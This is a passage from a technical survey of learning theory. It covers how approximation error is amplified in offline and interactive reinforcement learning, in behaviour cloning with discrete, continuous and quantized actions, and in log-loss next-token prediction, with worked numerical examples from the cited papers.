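This coefficient never exceeds $C_{\text{conc}}$ and can be far smaller. Amortila and colleagues show that if the class consists of linear functions of a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, the coefficient equals the largest ratio $\theta^\top\Sigma_\pi\theta/\theta^\top\Sigma_\mu\theta$, where $\Sigma_\pi$ and $\Sigma_\mu$ are the averages of $\phi\phi^\top$ under the corresponding distributions. The data then only have to cover the relevant directions in feature space, even if they don't include the relevant actions.

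In one example, a one-step problem has $d$ equally common recorded actions whose feature vectors are the $d$ coordinate vectors. Another action never occurs in the data, and each of its features is $1/\sqrt d$. Concentrability is infinite, but the transfer coefficient is $d$. If rewards are exactly linear in the features, the rewards of the recorded actions determine the reward of the unrecorded action.

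If rewards are only within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function, the data do not determine the new action's reward. Suppose every recorded action has reward 0. The new action may have reward $(\sqrt d+1)\varepsilon$, since the linear function with all coefficients equal to $\varepsilon$ is then off by exactly $\varepsilon$ everywhere. By symmetry, its reward may also be $-(\sqrt d+1)\varepsilon$. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the reward could be 0.11 or $-0.11$, and the data are identical in both cases. Any learner, even one that randomizes, therefore loses at least 0.055 on average in one of the two cases. The unavoidable loss is thus of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\text{transfer}}}$, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it.

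### Searching with nearly accurate features

An interactive learner could try new actions, unless there are too many to try. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, built such a problem from a binary tree. The learner starts at the root and goes left or right at each of $H$ levels. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, so on each level one state has optimal value 1 and the rest have value 0.

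Now give every state a random feature vector of length 1. In high dimension such vectors are nearly orthogonal, so that any two have an inner product of at most $\varepsilon$. If the coefficients equal the feature vector of the valuable state, the linear prediction is 1 there and at most $\varepsilon$ in size elsewhere. The features therefore approximate the optimal values to within $\varepsilon$, and Du and colleagues show the same for the values of every policy. But one can draw these features without knowing where the reward is, so they do not help to find it. A learner that wants a policy within 1/2 of the best, with probability 0.9, needs on the order of

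$$\min\{|\mathcal S|,\,2^H,\,\exp(d\varepsilon^2/16)\}$$

trajectories, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. This holds even if it knows the whole tree apart from the location of the reward.

Du and colleagues interpret the difficulty as a distribution mismatch. The learner could fit the values on any fixed distribution with a moderate amount of data, but the distribution it needs is unknown.

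Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, determined how much error the learner has to accept. They consider a single choice among very many actions, with noiseless rewards within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function of $d$ features. For some feature sets, finding an action within $\Delta$ of the best takes at least

$$\tfrac12\exp\Big(\frac{d-1}{8}\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\Delta^2}\Big)$$

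queries on average. With 10,000 features and $\Delta=5\varepsilon$, this is more than $10^{21}$. For every feature set, however, about $4d\log\log d$ queries are enough for an error just above $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$. With 10,000 features, that means about 89,000 queries and an error of $285\varepsilon$. So a polynomial number of queries achieves an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, and no polynomial number guarantees $\varepsilon d^{0.49}$.

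The method behind the positive result chooses queries that cover all feature directions well, then fits a linear function by least squares. Let $G$ be the average of $aa^\top$ over the queried feature vectors $a$. The approximation errors at the queries change the prediction for an action $b$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b}$. The largest value of $b^\top G^{-1}b$ over all actions is the transfer coefficient of the queries. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the best choice of queries makes this coefficient exactly $d$, and Lattimore and colleagues use a small set of queries that achieves $2d$.

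Ordinary regression without a shift avoids the $\sqrt d$ factor because it measures average error, whereas a learner that picks the action with the highest prediction may pick the one whose prediction has the largest error. In problems with many steps, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$ if the learner has a simulator it can start from any state and the features approximate the values of every policy.

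### What the tree does not rule out

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, replied that the hard cases depend on uninformative features. The construction requires

$$\varepsilon\sqrt d\ge\sqrt{8\ln k}$$

for $k$ actions. With $2^{50}$ actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this means about 28,000 features, and $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is about 17. Features this numerous can reach an accuracy of 0.1 without containing any information about the rewards.

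If a few features achieve a small error $\varepsilon$, they must be informative. Van Roy and Dong prove that a learner with $d$ features can find an action within 1/4 of the best whenever $\varepsilon\sqrt d\le1/100$ and the coefficient vector has length at most 1. The learner repeatedly tries the action on which the linear functions still consistent with the data differ most. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.001$, it needs fewer than 2,800 trials, no matter how many actions there are.

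The two results are compatible, and a later version of Du and colleagues' paper cites the reply as evidence that their dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $d$ is tight. The remaining disagreement is about which case is typical. Du and colleagues expect large $d$ in practice because the features are often the last layer of an overparameterised neural network. With 10,000 features, Van Roy and Dong's condition requires an error of at most 0.0001 for every action.

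The factor disappears for some feature sets with more structure. For kernel methods that choose their queries sequentially, earlier bounds on the total loss over $n$ rounds multiplied $n\varepsilon$ by the square root of a complexity measure similar to $d$. Maran and Szepesvári remove this multiplier, up to logarithms, for kernels whose complexity falls quickly enough on small regions. Their learner divides the domain into regions and fits each one separately, so an error in one region doesn't affect predictions in another.

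### Avoiding amplification under concentrability

If concentrability is finite, the new action in the linear example must appear in the data, and the learner can estimate its reward directly. Amortila and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for offline learning. They assume that some member of the class is within $\varepsilon$ of its own backup everywhere, and that every member's backup is within $\varepsilon$ of some member.

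Their learner uses disagreement-based regression, which compares two models only on inputs where they differ by at least $3\varepsilon$. For each candidate $f$, it builds the labels from $f$ itself and then checks whether any other member fits them better. With rewards between 0 and 1 and probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{conc}}\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

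for a constant $c$. The guarantee for the standard algorithm, which lacks the filter, has $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\text{conc}}}$ in place of $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C_{\text{conc}}=100$, the misspecification term falls from 1 to 0.1, ignoring constants, on a scale where the largest possible value is 10.

The two measures of coverage lead to different error guarantees. Amortila and colleagues extend the earlier lower bounds to offline learning and show that if only $C_{\text{transfer}}$ is finite, an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\text{transfer}}}$ is unavoidable even with unlimited data. If $C_{\text{conc}}$ is finite, the factor $\sqrt{C_{\text{transfer}}}$ disappears. Estimating every state separately would also remove it, as in plain regression, but the filtered method needs an amount of data that grows only with $C_{\text{conc}}$ and the logarithm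 of the class size.

However, concentrability is a strong assumption. In a tree with $k$ leaves, some leaf has probability at most $1/k$ under any data distribution, and some policy reaches that leaf with probability 1, so $C_{\text{conc}}\ge k$. The approximation error is no longer multiplied by $C_{\text{conc}}$, but the statistical error still is, and the learner needs exponentially many samples.

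As in plain regression, misspecification error is amplified again if it is small only on average over the data. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use such an average condition for backups. Their data contain only a total score for each trajectory, and their guarantee includes a term of order $\sqrt{HC}$ times the root-mean-square error of the best approximation to a backup, where $C$ is the concentrability of the best policy alone. With $H=10$, $C=100$ and an error of 0.01, this term is about 0.32.

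For interactive learning, Amortila and colleagues use coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, the lowest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve in a given environment. If each step has at most 50 combinations of state and action, it is at most 50. Their learner keeps all value functions that pass the filtered comparisons so far and follows the most optimistic one. If each episode's total reward is at most 1, its accumulated loss over $T$ episodes is of order

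$$\varepsilon HT+H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\,T\log(TH|\mathcal F|/\delta)\log T}.$$

The average loss per episode therefore tends to at most order $\varepsilon H$, with no factor of $C_{\text{cov}}$. Weaker conditions in the literature restrict only the Bellman errors, for instance by requiring that $d$ dimensions suffice to describe them. Under such conditions, any learner with a reasonable sample size may lose on the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per episode.

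### Estimating the value of a fixed policy

Predicting the value of a single policy is simpler because the learner has no actions to choose, but the approximation factor can still be arbitrarily large. In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) determined the best factor achievable with linear features and unlimited data.

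The standard method, least-squares temporal difference learning, solves $A\theta=b$ with

$$A=\mathbb E_\mu\big[\phi(s)(\phi(s)-\gamma\phi(s'))^\top\big],\qquad b=\mathbb E_\mu[\phi(s)\,r].$$

In the two-state example, let $p$ be the share of the data that starts in state 1. Then $A=0.4-1.2p$ and $\theta=0.01p/(0.4-1.2p)$. At $p=0.3$, the method predicts 0.15 for state 2, whose true value is 0. This error is 22.5 times the largest error of the best function in the class. At $p=0.33$, the ratio is about 250, and at $p=1/3$ there is no solution. Transitions from state 1 push $\theta$ up and those from state 2 pull it down. Near $p=1/3$ these effects almost cancel, so even the small reward has a large effect on $\theta$.

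Here the data cover both states, so a learner could instead estimate each state's value separately and pick the best $\theta$ afterwards. But if the data miss some states, no method can generally do much better than the standard one. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári show that two quantities determine the factor for root-mean-square error on the data. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under $\mu$, and let $\sigma_{\min}$ denote a matrix's smallest singular value. Let $m$ be the most that one step of transitions, followed by projection onto the features, can magnify a function's root-mean-square size on the data. The standard method has a factor of at most

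$$\sqrt{1+\kappa^2},\qquad\kappa=\frac{\gamma m}{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1/2}A\Sigma^{-1/2})}.$$

For example, $m$ is infinite if all the data come from one state that leads to an unrecorded state. The value of the recorded state then depends on rewards missing from the data. The other quantity, $\sigma_{\min}$, describes a single algorithm but limits every learner. If $A=0$, infinitely many functions in the class can each be the exact value function of some environment that fits the data.

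The optimal factors are as follows, with those involving $\kappa$ and $A$ correct up to constants when they are large:

| States in the data | What the learner observes | Factor for root-mean-square error | Factor for largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | the states | 1 | 1 |
| all | only their features | $\kappa$ | $2/(1-\gamma)$ |
| some | either | $\kappa$ | $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ |

The lower bounds are worst cases over problems with the same parameters, so a particular problem may be easier. The factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 20 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 200 for $\gamma=0.99$. A learner can achieve this factor by merging all states with the same features into one and solving the resulting model. The amount of data it needs grows with the number of distinct feature vectors, and its predictions need not be linear in the features.

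### When the data cover only one good policy

Concentrability requires data on every policy the learner might output, including bad ones. Records of competent driving, for example, contain few crashes. A more realistic goal is to do as well as any policy that the data do cover.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study this goal for linear value functions. The inherent Bellman error $\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}$ is the largest distance between the backup of a linear value function and the nearest linear function. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its loss relative to a covered policy is at most

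$$\text{coverage}\times\text{poly}(d,H)\times\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

The coverage term measures how well the data cover the policy's average feature vector at each step. The square root is unusual, because the loss grows only linearly in $\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}$ if the data cover the whole state space or the learner can interact with the environment. With the square root, an inherent Bellman error of 0.0001 contributes 0.01 instead of 0.0001, before the other factors. Golowich and Moitra prove that no offline algorithm can improve on the square root, even with two features, two steps, four actions and good coverage.

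The argument starts from a choice between two final actions with features $(1,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}/2)$ and $(-1,\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}/2)$. A learner can tell from the data that the second feature is worth 1 per unit, but not whether the first is worth 1 or $-1$. A policy that picks both actions equally often earns exactly 1 in either case, since the unknown part cancels. A learner that maximises the known part picks the second action. Compared with the equal-probability policy, it gains $\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}/2$ from the second feature, but loses 1 from the first if that feature is worth 1.

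Choosing at random would solve this small problem, so the full construction adds states where the known difference between the actions is larger and choosing at random performs poorly. The same trade-off applies to the algorithm, which adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to the coefficients before choosing the best action. The backups of the resulting policies are linear up to an error that grows like $\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}/\sigma$. More noise reduces this error but leads to worse actions, and the best compromise is $\sigma\approx\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}}$.

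In the lower bound, the covered policy is not optimal. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether a linear rate is possible when the data cover an optimal policy. Even less is known about general model classes. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still no theory that sharply characterizes how approximation error, statistical error and coverage interact and also provides algorithms that tolerate both misspecification and partial coverage.

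## Imitation when the learner can represent the expert

Behaviour cloning copies an expert's actions directly, without using value functions. If the policy class contains the expert's policy, only the mismatch between the states the expert visits and those the learned policy visits can amplify errors.

### How single mistakes add up

Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the expert at a step, averaged over the $H$ steps and the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the policy's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows like $\varepsilon H^2$.

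To see why, run both policies from the same start with the same random events. They visit the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they have parted by step $h$ is at most the sum of the disagreement probabilities so far, which is at most $H\varepsilon$. After that, the learned policy may pay the full cost of 1 at every step, so

$$\text{excess cost}\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}P(\text{parted by step }h)\le H\cdot H\varepsilon=\varepsilon H^2.$$

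With $\varepsilon=0.001$ at every step and $H=100$, a policy that never recovers from a mistake has an expected excess cost of $\sum_{h=1}^{100}(1-0.999^h)$, or about 4.9. If the policy corrects every mistake at once, each mistake costs 1 and the expected total is $100\times0.001=0.1$. With 200 steps, the two figures are 18.8 and 0.2. A policy that cannot recover attains the bound of 10 for 100 steps if it errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and makes no new mistakes afterwards.

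*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a bound that is linear in $H$ for tasks that allow recovery. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the excess cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$. Here, however, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states the learned policy visits, which the expert's recordings may not cover.

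### Treating a whole trajectory as one example

With $n$ recorded trajectories and a finite policy class $\Pi$, standard theory bounds the error rate by order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Combined with the quadratic bound, this suggests that the number of trajectories needed grows like $H^2$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this conclusion is too pessimistic. They assume that the class contains the expert and that the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and $R$. The learner minimises the log loss

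$$\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{h=1}^H\log\frac1{\pi(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)},$$

where $x_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and the expert's action at step $h$ of trajectory $i$.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities don't depend on the policy, so minimising the log loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation over distributions of whole trajectories, where each trajectory is one independent example regardless of its length.

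Two distances between trajectory distributions $P$ and $Q$ matter here. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The squared Hellinger distance is

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2,$$

with the sum over all trajectories $\tau$. Maximum likelihood controls the Hellinger distance well. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's trajectory distribution satisfies $D^2\le2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, with no mention of the horizon. Total variation controls the reward, because two distributions at distance $q$ can differ by at most $Rq$ in expected total reward.

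For a deterministic expert, the two distances are easy to connect. Let $q$ be the probability that the learned policy departs from the expert at least once during its own run. The expert never produces such a trajectory, so these trajectories alone contribute $q$ to $D^2$. On all other trajectories, the learned policy's probability is at most the expert's, so the total variation distance is exactly $q$. Therefore

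$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le Rq\le R\,D^2\le\frac{2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds no error in this argument, because a run without any departure passes only through states on an expert trajectory. So $q$ is also the chance that the learned policy would disagree with the expert somewhere along a recorded expert trajectory.

Foster and colleagues state the result with larger constants, as $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With a million policies, 10,000 trajectories and $R=1$, the expected loss is at most 0.014 with 95% confidence, regardless of how many steps the task has.

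If every policy in the class is deterministic, a counting argument gives the same rate without log loss. A policy that differs from the expert on a fraction $q$ of trajectories agrees with all $n$ recorded trajectories with probability $(1-q)^n$, which falls exponentially in $n$. Log loss extends the result to classes with randomised policies.

### Why the quadratic bound still holds

Ross and Bagnell's bound uses the error rate per step, which does not capture how mistakes are distributed over trajectories. Suppose two imitators each go wrong in 1% of trajectories, with 100 steps and a reward of up to 1 per step. In those trajectories, the first errs only at the first step, so $\varepsilon=0.0001$, while the second errs at every step, so $\varepsilon=0.01$. Neither can lose more than 1 on average, which is 1% of the maximum total reward of 100. The quadratic bound gives 1 for the first imitator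 but 100 for the second.

The older analysis of behaviour cloning combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. For a given sample size, the error rate is highest when mistakes are concentrated in a few trajectories, but a mistake does the most damage when it is the only one in its trajectory.

If mistakes are spread evenly, a longer horizon also lowers the largest error rate consistent with the data. When $H$ rises from 100 to 1,000 with the same bound on $q$, $\varepsilon$ must fall from about 0.001 to 0.0001. The expected cost without recovery then rises from 4.9 to about 48, in proportion to the horizon. If $\varepsilon$ had stayed at 0.001, the cost would have been 368.

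Experts that randomise are harder to imitate because total variation can be as large as order $D$ instead of $D^2$. The bound on the lost reward becomes order $R\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$, which is 0.041 instead of 0.0017 in the example with a million policies, ignoring constants. Foster and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in general, but their bound improves when the expert's random choices have little effect on its reward.

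### Where the horizon comes back

The bound can still depend on the horizon $H$ through $R$ and $|\Pi|$. If each step can earn a reward of 1, then $R=H$ and the bound is linear in $H$. Foster and colleagues show that no method can do better than order $H/n$ in general, even if it can query the expert.

The number of policies depends on whether they use the same parameters at every step. With 50 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{50}$ deterministic policies that apply one rule throughout, and the logarithm of this number is 69. If the policy may use a different rule at each of 100 steps, the logarithm is 6,931. With 100,000 trajectories, $R\log|\Pi|/n$ comes to:

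| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | 0.0007 | 0.07 |
| Reward up to 1 at each step | 0.07 | 6.9 |

The last entry grows like $H^2$. Earlier work cited by Foster and colleagues proved that this is the best possible offline rate for such policies. Most neural network policies share parameters across steps, so the left column is more relevant in practice.

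Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural network experts on tasks of different lengths, with rewards rescaled to keep the total constant. The loss did not grow noticeably with the horizon in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order. There, the expert network also needed larger weights for longer sequences, which suggests the policy class had to become more complex.

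Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the assumption that the learner's model class contains the expert. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on arithmetic and mathematics problems, then used the trained models as experts for copies of the original models to imitate. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert. Supervised training on the expert's answers matched the expert's accuracy, and gathering feedback on the imitator's own answers brought no further gain. When the supervision came from solutions or a larger model outside the imitator's class, supervised training fell well short.

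Even when the learner's class contains the expert, the recordings must come from the policy the learner wants to match. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action is replaced by a random one with probability $\eta$ at each step. Even if the learner knows the noise and its class contains the clean expert, an offline learner may still need a number of trajectories proportional to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ to compete with the clean expert. For 5% noise, this factor is about 190 at $H=100$ and 32,000 at $H=200$.

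Maximum likelihood still learns the noisy expert's trajectory distribution. But two clean experts may differ only in how they act in a state that takes many correct actions to reach. At 5% noise, only 0.6% of trajectories have 100 correct steps in a row, so the noisy recordings of the two experts are almost the same.

### Continuous actions

A robot's motor commands are real numbers, and a learned policy will almost never output exactly the same number as the expert. In a simple example from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), a learner with $n$ noiseless samples can estimate a function of bounded slope to within order $1/n$, but in the worst case its estimate is never exactly right at a new point. The probability $q$ of some disagreement is then 1, and the trajectory argument gives no useful bound.

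When the learner can represent the expert, its performance depends on how small errors grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie assume that the system is exponentially stable, both on its own and under the expert's control, so the effect of any disturbance fades. Changing the action at one step by $\Delta$ changes the state $t$ steps later by at most $C\rho^t\Delta$, with $\rho<1$. If $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, an action error of 0.01 at every step moves the state by at most 0.1 in total.

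These conditions seem favourable, but the definition treats the errors as a given sequence. A learned policy reacts to the state, so its errors feed back into its later actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie construct problems where a learner can imitate the expert on the expert's states with an error of order $\varepsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$, where $k$ is the dimension of a function it has to learn and $s$ is that function's smoothness. But for every learner that returns smooth deterministic policies, some problem in the family gives an execution error of at least order

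$$\min\{1.05^H\varepsilon_n,\ c\},$$

where $c$ depends on how smooth the policies must be. The factor $1.05^H$ is 131 at $H=100$ and about 17,000 at $H=200$. More data still reduce the error, but the amount needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

The proof uses two possible systems that look the same in the expert's data. In one version, the state has two coordinates $(x_1,x_2)$, and the policy adds an action to each. Without any action, the next state is

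$$\text{system A: }(1.5x_1+0.75x_2,\ -0.75x_1),\qquad\text{system B: }(-0.875x_1+0.75x_2,\ 0).$$

Both systems return to zero on their own, and each expert brings its system to zero in one step. The relevant recordings all start with $x_1=0$, where both experts add $-0.75x_2$ to the first coordinate. A learner therefore cannot tell from these recordings how either expert would respond to a nonzero $x_1$.

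A smooth policy is approximately linear near zero. Suppose it copies the experts' reaction to $x_2$ and adds $a\,x_1$ to the first coordinate. Each step then multiplies $x_1$ by $1.5+a$ in system A and by $a-0.875$ in system B. These factors differ by 2.375 for every $a$, so at least one has an absolute value of at least 1.1875. An error of 0.001 in $x_1$ can therefore exceed 1 after 41 steps. The full construction adds a separate region of starting states where the expert's action is a nonlinear function that is hard to learn exactly, which makes such errors inevitable.

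Taking no action would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a problem, the cloned policy's execution error rose during training while its validation error fell, and random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies.

### Exceptions to the exponential bound

The lower bound covers every algorithm that returns smooth deterministic policies, including offline reinforcement learning, and it still holds if the policy adds noise that does not depend on the state. A policy that changes over time can avoid the bound in this construction. In the example, alternating between $a=-1.5$ and $a=0.875$ brings $x_1$ to zero within two steps in both systems, and the magnitude of $x_1$ grows by a factor of at most 2.375 before then. A policy could also avoid the bound by inferring the system from the first few steps, switching abruptly between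 responses according to the size of $x_1$, or choosing between the two values of $a$ at random.

Randomising the policy does not fully solve the problem. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie study a broad class of randomised policies whose average action varies smoothly with the state. They prove that the execution error, measured so that large failures count more, either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with data than the error on the expert's states.

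Many robotics systems predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out without observing the state in between, which is called action chunking. If the dynamics are stable, earlier errors shrink during each chunk, before the policy can react to them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that with stable dynamics and long enough chunks, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability parameters.

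Plain behaviour cloning with smooth policies has an error that grows only polynomially with the horizon if the expert's states are spread out enough, for instance because the expert adds exploratory noise. This requires the expert to stabilise the system, but the system need not be stable without control. A learner that knows the dynamics can also consider only policies that keep the system stable, although finding one may take a lot of computation.

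Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove that when a system is unstable without control and its dynamics are unknown, every offline learner can have an error of order $2^H\varepsilon_n$, up to a constant ceiling, whatever policy class it uses. This holds even if the policies are random, abrupt or dependent on history. The construction needs a state with at least $8\log(2H)$ dimensions, which is 43 for $H=100$.

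These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking task also had continuous actions and a deterministic expert, but its loss did not grow with the horizon.

### Rounding actions to a grid

Another way to handle continuous actions is to round them to a finite grid, which lets a robot policy predict actions the way a language model predicts words. The learned policy can then match the rounded expert exactly, so log loss and the Hellinger distance become useful again. But the robot executes the rounded action, whereas the recorded states followed from the expert's exact action. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) studies this mismatch, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

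Let $\varepsilon_q$ be the size of the rounding error and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. For randomised experts, Cao and Xie bound the lost reward by order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+H^2\varepsilon_q.$$

They assume exponentially stable dynamics, a class that contains the rounded expert, and policies whose action probabilities change gradually with the state. For deterministic experts, they prove that offline learners which fit each step's policy without using later steps can lose order

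$$H\Big(\frac1n+\varepsilon_q\Big),$$

even when the dynamics are stable.

Suppose actions range from $-1$ to 1 and the grid divides this range into 256 equal intervals, so that rounding to the midpoint changes an action by at most 0.0039. With $H=100$ and unlimited data, the lower bound is 0.39 out of a possible 100, ignoring constants, while the upper bound for randomised experts is 39. Halving the rounding error requires twice as many intervals in each dimension of the action. With six dimensions, this multiplies the number of actions by 64, which can make the policy class larger and increase the statistical error.

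Cao and Xie reduce $H^2\varepsilon_q$ to $H\varepsilon_q$ by also learning a model of the environment. The learner simulates a whole trajectory from the initial state, then executes the simulated actions without reacting to the real states. This removes the condition on how gradually the policy changes, but it also requires a well-specified class for the transitions.

The method of rounding also matters. A uniform grid limits the error for every action, whereas a learned set of representative actions may have a small error only on average over the expert's data. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert for which the learned set has an average error of order $\varepsilon_q$, but the rounded expert loses a constant amount of reward per step, even with unlimited data. The loss occurs because the rounded policy can jump between distant actions when the state changes slightly,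 which takes it to states that the expert rarely visits.

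## Imitation and next-token prediction when the learner cannot represent the expert

Many policy classes do not contain the expert's policy. A small language model cannot reproduce everything in the text it trains on, and a robot may lack a sensor for something its human demonstrator could see. Maximum likelihood still converges to a policy in the class, but that policy can be worse than the best one by a factor that grows with the length of the trajectory. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine how much of this growth comes from the training objective, from limited computation and from the data.

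### Tokens as actions

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. This is an imitation problem in which the state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token $a_h$. The transition appends the token to the state, and the horizon $H$ is the length of the text. Pre-training maximises the total log-probability of the recorded tokens, each given its prompt and the tokens before it. This is behaviour cloning with log loss, and the expert is whoever wrote the texts. The model is trained to continue the expert's tokens, but when it generates text it has to continue its own.

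Let $P_\pi$ be the distribution of prompt and text when policy $\pi$ writes the text, and $P^\star$ the same distribution for the expert. If rewards for the whole text lie between 0 and 1, the total variation distance between the two is exactly the largest possible loss of reward, and a small Hellinger distance $D$ again keeps it small. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore look for learners that satisfy

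$$D^2(P_{\hat\pi},P^\star)\le C_{\text{apx}}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(P_\pi,P^\star)+\text{statistical error}.$$

If the class contains the expert, the minimum is zero and log loss has the horizon-free guarantee of the previous section. Otherwise, the approximation factor $C_{\text{apx}}$ determines how much error remains with unlimited data.

### How log loss picks the wrong model

Suppose every text has 1,000 tokens, each 0 or 1. On 99.9% of prompts, the expert tosses a fair coin for each token. On the other 0.1%, it writes only ones. The class contains two models:

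- The good model is exact on the common prompts. On the rare ones, it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1, which costs $\log10\approx2.3$ nats per token. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.)
- The rival is slightly wrong everywhere. It writes a one with probability 0.532 on common prompts and 0.998 on rare ones, which costs about 0.002 nats per token.

| | Good model | Rival |
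|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of whole texts | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.79 |
| Largest possible loss of reward | 0.001 | 0.68 |

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the rival because it has the smaller divergence. The squared Hellinger distance on a single prompt is at most 2, so the rare prompts contribute at most 0.002, however badly the model does on them. But log loss is unbounded, and the good model incurs about 2,300 nats on each rare text. These texts alone account for its average of 2.3 nats.

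Each token depends only on the prompt, so the rival's early mistakes do not cause its later ones. The amplification therefore comes from how log loss weights rare texts, not from the compounding errors described in the previous section.

A short argument limits how bad the choice can be with unlimited data. Let $\bar\pi$ be the best model in Hellinger distance, and suppose that the expert never gives a token more than $W$ times the probability that a model in the class gives it. Then

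$$D^2(P_{\hat\pi},P^\star)\le\mathrm{KL}(P^\star\|P_{\hat\pi})\le\mathrm{KL}(P^\star\|P_{\bar\pi})\le(2+H\log W)\,D^2(P_{\bar\pi},P^\star).$$

The first inequality holds for any two distributions, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ minimises the divergence. The third holds because the probability ratio of a whole text is at most $W^H$, so the divergence is at most $(2+\log W^H)$ times the squared Hellinger distance. In the example, $W=10$ and the four quantities are 0.79, 2.0, 2.3 and 4.6.

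Rohatgi and colleagues prove that log loss can amplify error by a factor of order $H\log W$. In their construction, the expert repeats one symbol throughout each text, but uses a different symbol on a small share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. The good model gives that different symbol a probability of only $1/W$. The rival errs only on the first token, and only for a group of prompts $H\log W$ times as common, where it gives the correct token a probability of 4/5. With $H=1{,}000$ and $W=10$, that group is about 2,300 times as common, so $\varepsilon$ must be below roughly 0.0004, and a rare class of 0.1% would be too large. At $\varepsilon=0.0004$, the divergence is 0.92 for the good model and 0.21 for the rival, so log loss favors the rival, even though its squared distance is 0.19 and the good model's is 0.0008. The amplification is about 240, compared with about 390 in the coin example.

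The same conflict can arise in an ordinary parametric class. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* describes a class with a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The expert behaves as in the coin example, but the rare prompts have probability $1/H$. Increasing $\theta$ makes a 1 much more likely on the rare prompts and slightly more likely on the common prompts. The model with $\theta=0$ is exact on the common prompts, but maximum likelihood always gives $\theta=1$. For $H=1{,}000$, using $\theta=1$ instead of $\theta=0$ raises the squared distance from 0.002 to 0.063, a factor of about 32. For $H=10{,}000$, the factor is about 310.

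### The rho-estimator

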